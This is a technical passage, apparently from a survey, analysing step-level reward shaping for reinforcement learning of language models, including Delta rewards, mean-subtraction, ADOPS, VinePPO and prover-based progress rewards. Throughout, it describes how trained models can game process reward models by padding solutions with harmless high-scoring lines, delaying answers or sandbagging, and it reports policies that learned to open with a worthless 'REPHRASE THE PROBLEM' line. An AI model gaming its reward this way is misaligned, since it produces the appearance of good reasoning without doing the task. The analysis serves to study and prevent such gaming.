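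The paper's main results look larger because they compare each trained model with the same model before training. For example, the sampled accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct rose from 52.76% to 81.22%, but training with the outcome reward alone raised it to 79.95%. Much of that rise may come from fixing the model's output, since before this training the model often produced strange characters when sampled.

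### How Delta differs from exact shaping

A progress reward is positive when a step raises the score. Delta has the opposite sign and is positive when the next step has a lower score. In the five-step example, the weak second step lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.6. A progress reward would give that step −0.3, whereas Delta gives +0.3 to the step before it.

Delta's rewards make more sense when the trainer adds them up from a given step to the end. Gao and colleagues prove that the return-to-go at step $k$ is

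$$G_k = \begin{cases} \alpha x_k + C & \text{if } k < K \\ C & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

where $C$ is the outcome reward and $\alpha$ is the weight of the step rewards, which they set to 1. If the five-step solution has the right answer, its returns-to-go are 5.9, 5.6, 5.8, 5.7 and 5. The weak second step therefore gets less weight than the steps on either side of it. With summed scores, the first step would get 8.9, because it would also receive credit for every later score.

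A more general theory of shaping shows where Delta departs from the exact form. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, describe a family of methods called generalized reward matching (GRM), in which the trainer takes back every added reward. Without discounting, the reward for step $k$ is

$$r_k = x_k - \sum_{j \le k} m_{k,j}\, x_j$$

where $m_{k,j}$ is the share of step $j$'s score that the trainer takes back at step $k$. They prove that the best policies stay the same under two conditions. The shares of each score must add up to 1, and the trainer must not take back a score before the step that earns it.

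The simplest useful member of the family subtracts each score one step after adding it. In the example, this gives rewards of 0.9, −0.3, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.7, which add up to zero. This is exact shaping with the latest score as the potential. Delta breaks both conditions because it never subtracts the first score and subtracts the others one step too early.

Delta keeps the first score, so its total depends on how the solution begins. The effect is limited. A PRM score is at most 1 and a right answer earns 5, so a right solution always earns more than a wrong one. But a model that often fails may have to give up some of one reward to get more of the other. An opening line that scores 0.1 higher makes up for a 2-percentage-point drop in the success rate. A one-step solution gets no step reward, so a model can earn up to 1 point by putting a safe sentence before it.

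Taking back the other scores too early has a larger effect on training. Gao and colleagues give the policy gradient for Delta as

$$\sum_{k} \nabla \log \pi(\text{step } k \mid \text{prefix})\,\left(\alpha x_k + C\right)$$

with the last step weighted by $C$ alone. This is not the gradient of the expected total reward. The total is $\alpha x_1 + C$, and from the second step onwards $x_1$ is already fixed, so it acts only as a baseline. The gradient of the total would therefore use the PRM's score only for the first step and the outcome reward for all the others.

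The discrepancy arises because a policy gradient normally ignores rewards from before the current step, which the step usually cannot change. Under Delta, however, the reward for step 2 includes $-x_3$, so a high score for step 3 lowers the reward for step 2 by the same amount. The return-to-go from step 3 includes the gain from that score but not the loss at step 2. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general condition that a step's shaping reward must not depend on later actions.

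In effect, the update rewards each step except the last for its own score and ignores all later scores. This stops scores from accumulating, but a harmless remark that scores 0.98 still gets 0.08 more weight than a real calculation that scores 0.9, if both lead equally often to the right answer. The model also has an incentive to delay the ending, because adding a harmless line first has a return-to-go of $0.98 + C$, while finishing immediately has a return-to-go of only $C$. Clipping the scores first removes this incentive, because a clipped score is never positive.

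Forbes and colleagues describe a 2003 analysis of rewards in this form by Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan. The potential in that analysis depends on both the state and the next action, and Delta corresponds to setting it to minus the step's score. The guarantee holds only if the agent adds the potential back when it chooses an action. For Delta, this correction would cancel the step's own score and leave only the outcome reward. Delta is useful because it keeps that score as a local signal, but this also means it is not exact shaping.

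### Subtracting the mean score

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, propose two replacements for Delta. One is a version of GRM that subtracts the mean score of the solution from every step:

$$r_k = x_k - \bar{x}, \qquad \bar{x} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} x_j$$

In GRM's terms, the trainer takes back an equal share, $1/K$, of every score at every step, so each step's reward is its score minus the mean score. The step rewards therefore add up to zero, and a solution's total reward is its outcome reward. In the five-step example, the mean is 0.78 and the step rewards are 0.12, −0.18, 0.02, −0.08 and 0.12. Adding three copies of the third step raises the mean to 0.7875, but the step rewards still add up to zero.

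This method lets the trainer take back a score early, since the mean includes scores that the model has yet to earn. Total reward still ranks whole solutions in exactly the same order as the outcome reward. But if the trainer uses GRPO to compare the totals of whole solutions, the PRM has no effect.

If the trainer instead uses each step's return-to-go, the scores affect the update, but the guarantee about totals no longer applies to the update. Suppose the model adds a harmless remark that scores 0.98 to the five-step solution. The mean rises to 0.813, so the remark receives about +0.17. The five earlier steps together lose the same amount, but the remark's return-to-go excludes that loss. Harmless lines with above-average scores can therefore still gain weight, as they can under the normalisation in *DeepSeekMath*.

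### Adjusting only the rewards that change the ranking

The other replacement comes from action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), which Forbes, Wang and colleagues developed for game-playing agents in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025). ADOPS lets the added reward differ between actions, as long as the best actions stay best and every worse action stays worse. The trainer changes the added reward only where it would break this rule, and only as much as necessary.

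The original method estimates the value of each action with neural networks. The version for language models compares finished solutions instead, because each step leads to a known prefix and a program can check the final answer. It finds the highest total step reward among the correct solutions and raises the totals of the other correct solutions to match. If an incorrect solution's total would equal or exceed that level, the trainer lowers it to just below.

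Suppose right answers earn 1 and four solutions to a prompt have the step totals in the table. The highest step total of a right solution is 5, so both right solutions get a return of 6. The trainer sets the padded wrong solution's return 0.01 below theirs. The last column shows the advantages GRPO would compute from the adjusted returns.

| Solution | Step total | Original return | Adjusted return | GRPO advantage |
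| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, short | 3 | 4 | 6 | +0.58 |
| Right, longer | 5 | 6 | 6 | +0.58 |
| Wrong, padded | 9 | 9 | 5.99 | +0.57 |
| Wrong, unpadded | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1.73 |

The ranking is now correct, but the padded wrong solution gets almost the same advantage as the right ones, so this update would still make padding more likely. A larger gap between right and wrong solutions would reduce the problem.

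### A test on stored solutions

Forbes and colleagues tested these methods on about 84,000 stored solutions to 5,750 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects. The solutions come from *VersaPRM* (2025). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote them, and another language model labelled their steps. A good step counts as 1 and a poor one as −1.

For each question, Forbes and colleagues calculated the total return of every solution and compared it with the highest one. A false positive is a wrong solution that ties for the highest return, and a false negative is a correct solution that falls below it. The figures are percentages of all solutions.

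| Step reward | False positives | False negatives | Right, highest return | Wrong, lower return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original labels, summed | 3.2% | 44.8% | 7.4% | 44.6% |
| Delta | 13.5% | 0.6% | 51.6% | 34.2% |
| Mean subtraction (GRM) | 0% | 0% | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| ADOPS | 0% | 0% | 52.2% | 47.8% |

The 44.8% includes right solutions that ranked below other right solutions with more approved steps, so it does not mean that nearly half of the solutions were right but lost to wrong ones. Each question has about 15 solutions, and the summed labels usually put only one or two of them at the top. The share of these top solutions that were wrong, about 30%, is more informative.

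Delta's 13.5% may also overstate how often it ranks a wrong solution above a right one. With an outcome reward of 1, a right solution whose first step is good has a return of 2 under Delta, while a wrong one has at most 1. A wrong solution can therefore rank first only if no right solution to the same question has a good first step. Right solutions with poor first steps seem rare, given the 0.6% of false negatives. Many of the false positives may therefore come from questions with no right solution, where Delta can only rank one wrong solution above another, though Forbes and colleagues do not explain how they count such questions.

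The results for mean subtraction had to be zero because every total equals the outcome reward. The test by Forbes and colleagues shows which solutions would earn the most, but it does not show what a language model would learn, because they did not train one.

Their 2025 experiments did train agents, on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are so rare that agents usually need an extra reward for exploring. Agents scored no points when the whole exploration bonus was taken back at the end of the game. Because future rewards were discounted, the final deduction had to grow with the length of the game to cancel the earlier bonuses, by a factor of about 23,000 over 1,000 moves with a discount factor of 0.99. GRM with a one-step delay avoided the worst of this problem but still did worse than the plain bonus. A version of ADOPS that phased in its corrections during training did better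 than the plain bonus.

The growing deduction does not arise in undiscounted training of language models. The experiments still show that ADOPS can work when an agent trains on it.

### Potential differences that do not end at zero

Other recent step rewards are also potential differences, but their potential is not zero at the end of the solution. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) rewards individual commands in a proof, using feedback from the proof checker Lean. The paper writes these rewards as potential differences but claims no guarantee about the best policy. The form alone would not justify such a guarantee, since any step rewards on a written solution can be expressed that way.

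Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, do claim such a guarantee. They trained a reward model on 103,000 pairs of reasoning traces, all with right answers, to prefer the one that was better organised, sounder and less redundant. A wrong answer earns 0, and a right answer earns

$$r = 0.8 + 0.2\,q$$

where $q$ is the quality score of the whole trace, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their theorem states that this reward has the same set of best policies as the outcome reward alone.

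The potential in their proof is the quality score of the text so far if the final answer is right, and zero otherwise, so it depends on an answer the model has not yet written. It also fails the end condition, because a right solution ends with a potential equal to its quality score rather than zero. In their derivation, the total shaping reward equals this final score. They overlook the problem because they treat every step as if another followed.

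Suppose two correct solutions have quality scores of 0.9 and 0.5. The outcome reward gives both 1, but the new reward gives them 0.98 and 0.90, so only the first can still be best. The other half of the theorem still holds if the model can reach the best-rated correct solution every time, because the new best policy then always answers correctly. For a less capable model, the new reward can favor a less accurate policy. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time with a quality near 1 earns about 0.9, while one that always succeeds with a quality near 0 earns about 0.8.

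Across three models, the changed objective raised average accuracy by 2.0 to 3.9 points over the outcome reward alone, on both science and mathematics benchmarks. Using an existing PRM in the same formula gave gains of 0.2 to 2.8 points, which suggests that the quality of the scores matters as well as the formula. These gains do not depend on the theorem and may come from the preference among right answers that the theorem was meant to rule out.

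Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reward a step only when it beats the best score so far. The score $\ell_k$ is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the known right answer after step $k$. With $h_k$ as the highest score up to that point, the step reward is

$$g_k = \max(\ell_k - h_{k-1},\ 0) = h_k - h_{k-1}$$

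Suppose the score starts at −2.0 and the next five steps bring it to −1.5, −1.8, −1.5, −0.7 and −0.9. The rewards are 0.5, 0, 0, 0.8 and 0, because a step is rewarded only if it sets a new highest score. The third step only recovers what the second lost, so it earns nothing. The total is 1.3, which is the highest score minus the starting score. A model therefore cannot earn more by repeatedly lowering and raising the probability of the right answer.

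This reward is a difference in potential if the state includes the highest score so far, but the final potential varies between solutions. A solution to the pencil problem that works out 18 and then answers 22 keeps all the reward it earned along the way. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the potential form does not imply policy invariance for their full method. They also warn that longer solutions have more chances to reach a new highest score through noise, and that an invalid step earns reward if it makes the right answer more probable.

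Their main method adds up each solution's rewards, compares the totals within a group and gives every reasoning token in a solution the same advantage, so steps do not receive separate credit. A variant that distributed the credit among the steps averaged 64.4% on four text benchmarks, compared with 64.9% for the matching version that did not. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference is weak evidence that either version is better.

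The full method, which also trains the model to imitate its own correct solutions, beat GRPO with outcome rewards by 2.2 to 11.0 points on all eight datasets in the main comparison. In separate tests on a 3-billion-parameter text model, average accuracy was 63.9% with outcome rewards, 64.9% with the step reward added and 65.1% with imitation as well. On tasks with images, the score was 54.2% with outcome rewards, 53.0% with the step reward added and 59.0% with imitation as well. The step reward alone therefore accounts for about one point on text and does not explain the gain on images.

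*Tev* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, deliberately gives up policy invariance to reward partial progress. Its potential measures how much of the task the agent has completed and equals 1 exactly when the final check passes. Every successful attempt therefore earns more reward than every failed one, and successful attempts from the same start earn the same reward. An agent that can always succeed still does best by succeeding. If success is uncertain, however, an agent that reliably reaches 0.9 without passing earns more than one that passes half the time and otherwise reaches 0.2, because the second agent averages only 0.6.

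## Rewarding progress: the change in the chance of success

A progress reward is also a difference between successive scores, but its scores estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, so the reward for each step is its advantage, the amount by which the step changes that chance. The chance depends on which policy completes the solution. The trainer can measure it with the policy in training, which leaves the objective unchanged, or with a second policy, called a prover, which can change the objective.

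### Progress under the policy being trained

VinePPO, the method of Kazemnejad and colleagues, estimates the chance of success at each prefix by sampling new endings from it, normally nine. Every token in a step gets the change in this estimate over that step as its advantage. The model does not train on the sampled endings.

This improves credit because it replaces a single outcome with an average of several. With the outcome reward and an exact baseline, the line "5 × 12 = 60" gets +0.2 on average, with a variance of 0.21. With nine endings from each prefix, the average is still +0.2, but the variance falls to about 0.05. The average stays the same, so the expected gradient does too, and the model still learns to maximise the outcome reward.

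Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that the gradient is correct on average even with a single ending per prefix. Zhang adds that this holds only for the sampling procedure the trainer uses, and only if the endings are independent. The gradient's noise, however, depends on the number of endings. With one ending per prefix, the variance in the example would be 0.46, more than twice that of the outcome reward with an exact baseline. When Kazemnejad and colleagues compared 1, 3 and 9 endings, accuracy rose with each increase.

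In one published example, the model has to find the vertex of the parabola $y = -3x^2 - 30x - 81$. The step where it decides to complete the square gets +0.2, the step where it does so gets +0.5, and the other six steps get zero. In another example, two consecutive steps in adding a fraction to a whole number get −0.3 and +0.4, though both are routine and correct. Sampling error could produce such a pair. The estimated chance of success after the first step is also the starting estimate for the second, so if it is too low, the first step loses credit and the second gains it. With nine sampled endings per estimate and a true chance of 0.5, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of 0.24.

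Each training iteration took up to five times as long with VinePPO as with PPO for a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and up to twice as long for a 7-billion-parameter one. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time for the smaller model and two-thirds for the larger. The solutions in these experiments had at most 1,024 tokens. Longer solutions have more steps and so need more extra endings, and each ending is also longer, so the method would need far more compute for solutions of 30,000 tokens.

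### The step credit already present in GRPO

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, but answers in a group often begin with the same words. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that unmodified GRPO gives these shared openings step-level credit.

Suppose the model writes four answers to the pencil problem and two are right. Three answers, including both right ones, open with "5 × 12 = 60". Each right answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1, so the three copies of the shared line get +1, +1 and −1. Because these copies have the same text after the same prefix, only their total of +1 matters to the update. Scoring the line by its success rate gives the same result. Two of the three answers that contain it succeed, a rate of 0.67. Subtracting the group mean of 0.5 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.5 gives +0.33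 per copy, or +1 in total.

The proof assumes that every token in the group has equal weight in the loss and that the trainer makes only one update per batch, so clipping never applies. It describes the ordinary GRPO update in another way, without adding a reward or an objective. As in VinePPO, the success rate of answers that share a prefix estimates that prefix's value, but here the estimate uses answers that GRPO already samples for training.

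Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with groups of 6 and 36 answers, and reported that shared prefixes occur very often. But once an answer has diverged from all the others, the credit for its remaining tokens depends only on its own outcome. If the first mistake comes after the fiftieth step, the sampled answers probably no longer share a prefix there, so this implicit credit helps most near the beginning of an answer.

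Sullivan and Koller also see a defect in GRPO, which is that the total update on a shared step grows with the number of answers that contain it, so common steps outweigh rare ones. In their example, a successful answer gets negative credit for its opening because other answers with the same opening failed. Making an opening less likely is right if it usually fails, but it also makes the successful ending harder to reach again. Their variant, λ-GRPO, adds a normalising factor to correct this imbalance. It outperformed GRPO on reasoning benchmarks and trained about twice as fast.

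### Why reward the change and not the chance itself

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) add a progress reward to the outcome reward. They argue that a step reward should help the model find solutions that end correctly, rather than mainly measure whether each step is correct. A model may need trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps on its way to the answer.

A step's Q-value, the chance of success after it, is a poor reward for this purpose because it mixes the quality of the step with the quality of the prefix. Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the most promising. In their example, the search keeps a step that lowered the chance of success by 0.05, because it followed a good prefix, and discards one that raised the chance by 0.20 from a weaker prefix. The advantage, which is the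 change in the chance of success, separates the two effects and is negative when a step lowers that chance.

They therefore combine the outcome and the progress into what they call the effective reward:

$$Q^\pi(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\, A^\mu(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $Q^\pi$ is the chance that the policy $\pi$ succeeds after the step, $A^\mu$ is how much the step changes the success rate of the prover $\mu$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of progress. In a wrong solution, the outcome reward discourages every step, but the added term can still encourage the steps that raised the prover's success rate.

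If the prover is the policy itself, the added term changes nothing of substance. Since $A^\pi = Q^\pi - V^\pi$, the effective reward becomes

$$(1 + \alpha)\,Q^\pi(s_t, a_t) - \alpha V^\pi(s_t)$$

The last term depends only on the prefix, so it is a baseline, and the expected gradient is simply $1 + \alpha$ times the one from the outcome reward alone. Setlur and colleagues conclude that VinePPO, which measures progress under the current policy, should gain less than a method with a separate prover. However, VinePPO reduces the noise in the gradient, while a separate prover changes the expected gradient. Like methods with a separate prover, implicit PRMs measure progress under a policy other than the one being trained, in their case the fixed reference model.

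### Provers that are too strong or too weak

A very strong prover can finish the problem from almost any prefix, whether the latest step restates the question or makes a mistake, so every step has an advantage near zero. Every advantage is also near zero for a very weak prover, because it fails from almost any prefix. A useful prover has to succeed after some of the policy's steps and fail after others.

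Setlur and colleagues suggest making a prover from the policy. A best-of-$K$ prover samples $K$ endings from the policy and succeeds if any is right. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, this prover succeeds with probability $1 - (1-p)^K$. The table shows how this prover changes the advantage of two steps.

| Step | Policy's chance, before and after | Policy's advantage | Best-of-4 advantage | Best-of-32 advantage |
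| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "60 + 6 = 66" in the pencil problem | 0.70, 0.10 | −0.60 | −0.65 | −0.03 |
| A useful step on a hard problem | 0.01, 0.03 | +0.02 | +0.08 | +0.35 |

On the easy problem, the policy almost always recovers from the mistake in at least one of 32 attempts, so the signal disappears. The same number of attempts turns a barely visible improvement on the hard problem into a large one. The best number of attempts therefore depends on how often the policy already succeeds.

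A best-of-$K$ prover ranks possible next steps in the same order as its underlying policy, because the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds rises with the chance that each attempt does. It can only widen or narrow the gaps between the steps' chances of success. A prover based on a different model can also rank the steps differently.

### The theorem on good provers

Setlur and colleagues also try to characterise good provers mathematically. They consider one small update in an idealised setting, in which the trainer knows every value exactly and can adjust the probabilities at each prefix separately. With a learning rate $\epsilon$ and $\alpha = 1$, their theorem puts the improvement in the policy's success rate at no less than a constant times

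$$\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\mathrm{Var}_{a \sim \pi}\big(A^\mu(s,a)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big(A^\mu(s,a)\,A^\pi(s,a)\big)\right]$$

The variance measures how well the prover distinguishes between the steps that the policy is likely to write. The other term measures alignment. It is positive when steps that help the prover also tend to help the policy, and negative when steps that help one tend to hurt the other. Setlur and colleagues call a prover complementary if it distinguishes steps well and is not badly misaligned with the policy. Such a prover can be weaker than the policy, since the formula does not include the prover's overall success rate.

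A direct calculation supports the alignment term but not the variance term. A small update changes the probability of each step in proportion to how far its effective reward exceeds the average. The effect on the policy's success rate is that change multiplied by the policy's own advantage. To first order, the improvement is

$$\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big(A^\pi(s,a)^2\big) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big(A^\mu(s,a)\,A^\pi(s,a)\big)\right]$$

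The relevant variance is the policy's own, and the prover contributes only through alignment. The published proof reaches a different result because it reverses the sign of the difference between the new policy and the old one.

Suppose the policy chooses each of two plans half the time. After the good plan, the policy succeeds 1% of the time and the prover succeeds 90% of the time. Neither ever succeeds after the bad plan. The prover distinguishes the plans very well, so the theorem predicts a substantial improvement. But if the update makes the policy one percentage point more likely to choose the good plan, its success rate rises by only 0.01 percentage points, because it still completes that plan only 1% of the time.

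The prover may still help over many updates, because the policy now tries the good plan more often and so has more chances to learn how to complete it. This is the exploration benefit that Setlur and colleagues have in mind. The evidence for it comes from their experiments, since a bound on a single update cannot show it.

The correction also changes what the theorem implies for best-of-$K$ provers. Setlur and colleagues reason that when the policy's chance of success is at most about $1/K$, such a prover multiplies the variance by about $K^2$ and worsens the alignment by a factor of at most $K$. When this chance is small, the prover's advantages are about $K$ times the policy's, so the alignment is positive and about $K$ times the policy's own variance. The gain from the first update is therefore roughly proportional to $K$, not $K^2$.

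### A hidden sequence and two Gemma models

The first experiment is a toy task. A small policy network writes sequences of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 15 and earns a reward only if a hidden sequence of five tokens appears in the output. The prover is a simple rule that favours the next correct token, with a strength set by a single number. The policy starts at about the level of a prover with strength 5.

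With a prover of strength 10, the policy reached 100% accuracy in 350 iterations, while training on the outcome reward alone was ineffective. Only provers with strengths between about 8 and 15 helped. Outside this range, most advantages were close to zero, as expected from the argument about strong and weak provers. The trainer estimated each value almost exactly, using more than 100 samples, so this experiment does not test what happens when a learned model makes mistakes.

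For mathematics problems, Setlur and colleagues trained process advantage verifiers (PAVs), which predict progress under a prover. They sampled solutions, estimated the chance of success from each prefix using 20 completions, and fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on more than 300,000 prefixes. They concentrated the sampling on wrong solutions that had started well, up to the first step after which no completion succeeded. To estimate the progress made by a step, they subtracted the PAV's predicted chance of success before the step from its prediction after it.

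Setlur and colleagues first used the PAVs to guide beam search on competition problems from MATH. The search was over 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an outcome-supervised reward model, and reached the same accuracy with a fifth to two-thirds of the computation. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy, a best-of-4 prover beat both best-of-2 and best-of-32. When they used whole models as provers, the 27-billion-parameter policy did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than with itself.

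They then trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter policies with reinforcement learning. Both had already learned from example solutions and from their own correct answers. Adding the progress reward raised accuracy on the test problems by 11% for the smaller model and 15% for the larger. In both cases, this was more than 7% above training with outcome rewards alone, and the models reached the accuracy of outcome training in about a sixth of the iterations. (The abstract gives the more cautious figures of over 6% and five to six times.)

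The best prover for both policies was the 2-billion-parameter model. The policies soon surpassed it during training, yet its progress estimates continued to help them. This is good evidence that the policies were doing more than imitating a better model. Setlur and colleagues kept the provers fixed and suspect that updating them during training would help further.

The trained models also differed in the variety of their solutions. With up to 128 attempts per problem, the 2-billion-parameter model trained on progress was more than 7% more likely to find at least one right answer than the one trained on outcomes. With 64 or more attempts, the outcome-trained model did worse than it had before reinforcement learning. A likely reason is that outcome training concentrated the model on fewer approaches, while the progress reward also reinforced promising steps from failed solutions.

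### What happened with raw values

Setlur and colleagues also replaced the prover's advantage in the effective reward with its raw chance of success, $Q^\mu$. With strong provers, the policies learned to open every solution with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", then restated the question and mostly failed to solve it. One of the four published samples reaches a correct answer, $5n + 10$ for the sum of five consecutive integers. The same pattern appeared in several training runs.

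If a strong prover's chance is 0.95 before and after this worthless line, the line earns a reward of 0.95 under the raw value and zero under the advantage. If training used exact values for every possible next step, the choice between them would not matter, because they differ by an amount that depends only on the prefix. But training uses only a few sampled steps, so a large positive reward reinforces whichever step the model happened to write, and the model can settle on that step before it finds a better one. Setlur and colleagues say that a solution with a higher reward existed, but that training stayed at the worse one.

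### Progress as shaping

Setlur and colleagues present their reward as a potential difference, with the prover's chance of success as the potential. Over a complete solution, the intermediate chances cancel. Once the solution has ended, the prover has nothing left to do, so the last chance is just the outcome reward $R$:

$$\sum_t A^\mu(s_t, a_t) = R - V^\mu(s_0)$$

If the trainer adds $\alpha$ times this sum to the outcome reward, a solution earns $(1+\alpha)R - \alpha V^\mu(s_0)$ in total. The potential ends at the outcome reward rather than at zero, so the added reward only rescales the original objective and shifts it by a constant for each prompt. GRPO on whole solutions would cancel both the scale and the shift, so the prover would have no effect.

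The return-to-go gives the same result. At step $t$, it is $(1+\alpha)R - \alpha V^\mu(s_t)$, so the prover again contributes only a baseline. The prover affects training because Setlur and colleagues credit each step with only its own $A^\mu$, not the return-to-go of the progress rewards, and treat the prefixes as fixed samples from the previous version of the policy. This corresponds to setting $\lambda$ to 0 for the progress term in generalized advantage estimation. Ignoring later residuals would leave the expected gradient unchanged if the potential were the policy's true value, but a separate prover has a different value by design.

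This can change which step training reinforces more. Suppose the policy can continue a prefix with step A or step B. The first two rows of the table give the chances of success after each step. The other rows leave out the prover's value before the step because it is the same for both steps.

| | Step A | Step B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy's chance of success | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Prover's chance of success | 0.3 | 0.9 |
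| Effective reward, α = 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Effective reward, α = 1/6 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Effective reward, α = 3 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Expected return-to-go with progress rewards summed, α = 3 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The policy does better after step A, and summed progress rewards favour step A at every $\alpha$. The effective reward favours step B once $\alpha$ exceeds 1/6, because step B's 0.6 advantage under the prover, multiplied by $\alpha$, is then larger than its 0.1 shortfall under the policy. Setlur and colleagues used values of 3 and 5 for $\alpha$ in their training runs, so the prover had a strong influence.

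Choosing step B relies on the policy being able to learn to finish as the prover does. If the policy's chance of success after step B rises above 0.6, the change was worthwhile. If it stays at 0.5, training has made the policy less accurate, and the effective reward won't correct this as long as the prover stays the same. At a very large $\alpha$, the policy would choose the steps that help the prover most. It would then be at least as good as the prover, which is a low standard if the prover is weak. Setlur and colleagues note the resemblance to imitation learning and keep $Q^\pi$ in the reward for this reason.

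Crediting each step alone also removes a protection against errors in the PAV. Suppose an impressive but empty line raises the PAV's prediction from 0.5 to 0.8, and the next line brings it back to 0.5. The two changes would cancel if they were summed. With per-step credit, the empty line keeps its 0.3 and the next line takes the loss, so training can favour the empty line. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the PAV limit their method and suggest sampling endings from the prover during training instead, which would avoid a learned score but take more compute.

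### Asking for the answer early

Some methods from 2026 estimate the chance of success with less computation by interrupting the model and asking for its answer. *SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) divides each solution into 8 or 16 segments, with boundaries where the model was uncertain about the next token. At each boundary, the model gives several answers of at most 16 tokens each, and the share of right answers is the potential $\Phi$.

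This potential differs from the chance of success in VinePPO because the model must answer without reasoning further. After "5 × 12 = 60", a model might solve the pencil problem 70% of the time if it could write the remaining steps, but seldom guess 18 immediately. An early step that helps with later ones can therefore earn no reward.

The advantage of segment $k$ is

$$A_k = R + \alpha\left(\gamma_k\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\right)$$

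where $\alpha$ is 0.3 and the discount $\gamma_k$ falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer. A long segment that leaves the potential at 0.8 has a shaping term of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.08, so padding has a cost. If the potential is zero before and after the segment, the cost is zero at any length. The penalty therefore works best once the model can already answer some of the time.

Ai and colleagues compared SHAPE with GRPO and with Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT), a progress-based method from 2025, on five sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the average accuracy and the average number of tokens per solution.

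| Model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 tokens | 51.9%, 4,632 tokens | 54.7%, 4,165 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6%, 5,416 tokens | 57.1%, 4,238 tokens | 59.4%, 3,765 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 tokens | 74.2%, 8,295 tokens | 77.5%, 7,404 tokens |

SHAPE scored 2.6 to 3.8 points higher than GRPO and shortened solutions by 23% to 32%. It also largely eliminated a cluster of solutions that reached the 32,000-token limit under GRPO. Training with eight segments per solution took 1.17 times as much compute as training with one. Lowering the minimum discount from 0.9 to 0.7 made the penalty too strong, which led the model to cut its reasoning short.

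Ai and colleagues attribute MRT's weaker results to an incentive to sandbag. They write its advantage as $R + \alpha(R - \Phi(s_k))$, which gives a larger bonus for success after a prefix with low potential, and argue that the model may enter such prefixes on purpose. But $\Phi(s_k)$ depends only on the prefix, so it is a baseline here. The step that lowers the potential does not receive the later bonus, and the expected gradient does not reward sandbagging. They observed more frequent drops in potential late in MRT's training, but those drops need another explanation, such as noise.

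The paper makes only a limited claim about policy invariance. It says that the length-dependent discount deliberately alters the original policy, because the original objective does not penalize long solutions. It proves that every correct solution earns a higher total reward than every wrong one if $\alpha$ is below 0.5, but the reward can still change the ranking among correct solutions. The proof also concerns totals, whereas the update credits each segment with its own change in potential.

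In *TACO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to a model that answers questions about images and can run code to crop or enlarge them. They ask the model for an answer before the code runs and again after it has reasoned about the result. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0. The progress reward is the second score minus the first, so a tool call that turns a wrong answer into a right one earns 2, and one that does the reverse earns −2.

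The trainer normalises this difference within the group and applies it, with a weight of 0.15, to the whole attempt, except when the call did harm. A separate rule determines which parts of the attempt receive the advantage from the final answer. For example, if the model already had the right answer before the call, the earlier reasoning receives that advantage but the unnecessary call does not.

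The resulting 7-billion-parameter model averaged 68.1% on twelve benchmarks, against 63.7% for the best earlier model of its kind. In a more controlled comparison on five benchmarks, the full method reached 72.0%, and a version that rewarded the sum of the two scores instead of their difference reached 67.5%. With the sum, the model learned to write its answer early, so both probes found it. This version's training accuracy rose fastest at first but ended below that of ordinary GRPO. Removing the rule for distributing the final-answer advantage from the full method lowered its average to 70.0%.

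Feng and colleagues derive their reward from potential-based shaping but call this a soundness argument, not a guarantee of invariance, because the trainer applies the normalised reward to whole attempts and the probe only approximates the value of a prefix. The potentials also fail to cancel at the beginning. The first probe comes after the model has reasoned about the image, so the amount subtracted depends on what the model wrote. If two attempts both end correctly, one that was right before the call earns 0 and one that was wrong earns 2. Since the reward also applies to the reasoning before the call, it creates an incentive to delay finding the answer. Feng and colleagues prove that their reward resists changes that raise both probe scores equally, but delaying the answer lowers only the first score. Accuracy during training was still highest with the difference reward, so at a weight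 of 0.15 the incentive did not outweigh the benefit.

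## Bounding and gating step rewards

Delta and progress rewards limit padding by subtracting one score from another. Other fixes keep the scores but limit their total or restrict when they count. To judge such a fix, it helps to ask whether extra steps can raise the return and whether a wrong answer can outscore a right one. Under exact shaping, neither can happen, but the step scores then serve only as a baseline.

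### The minimum rule

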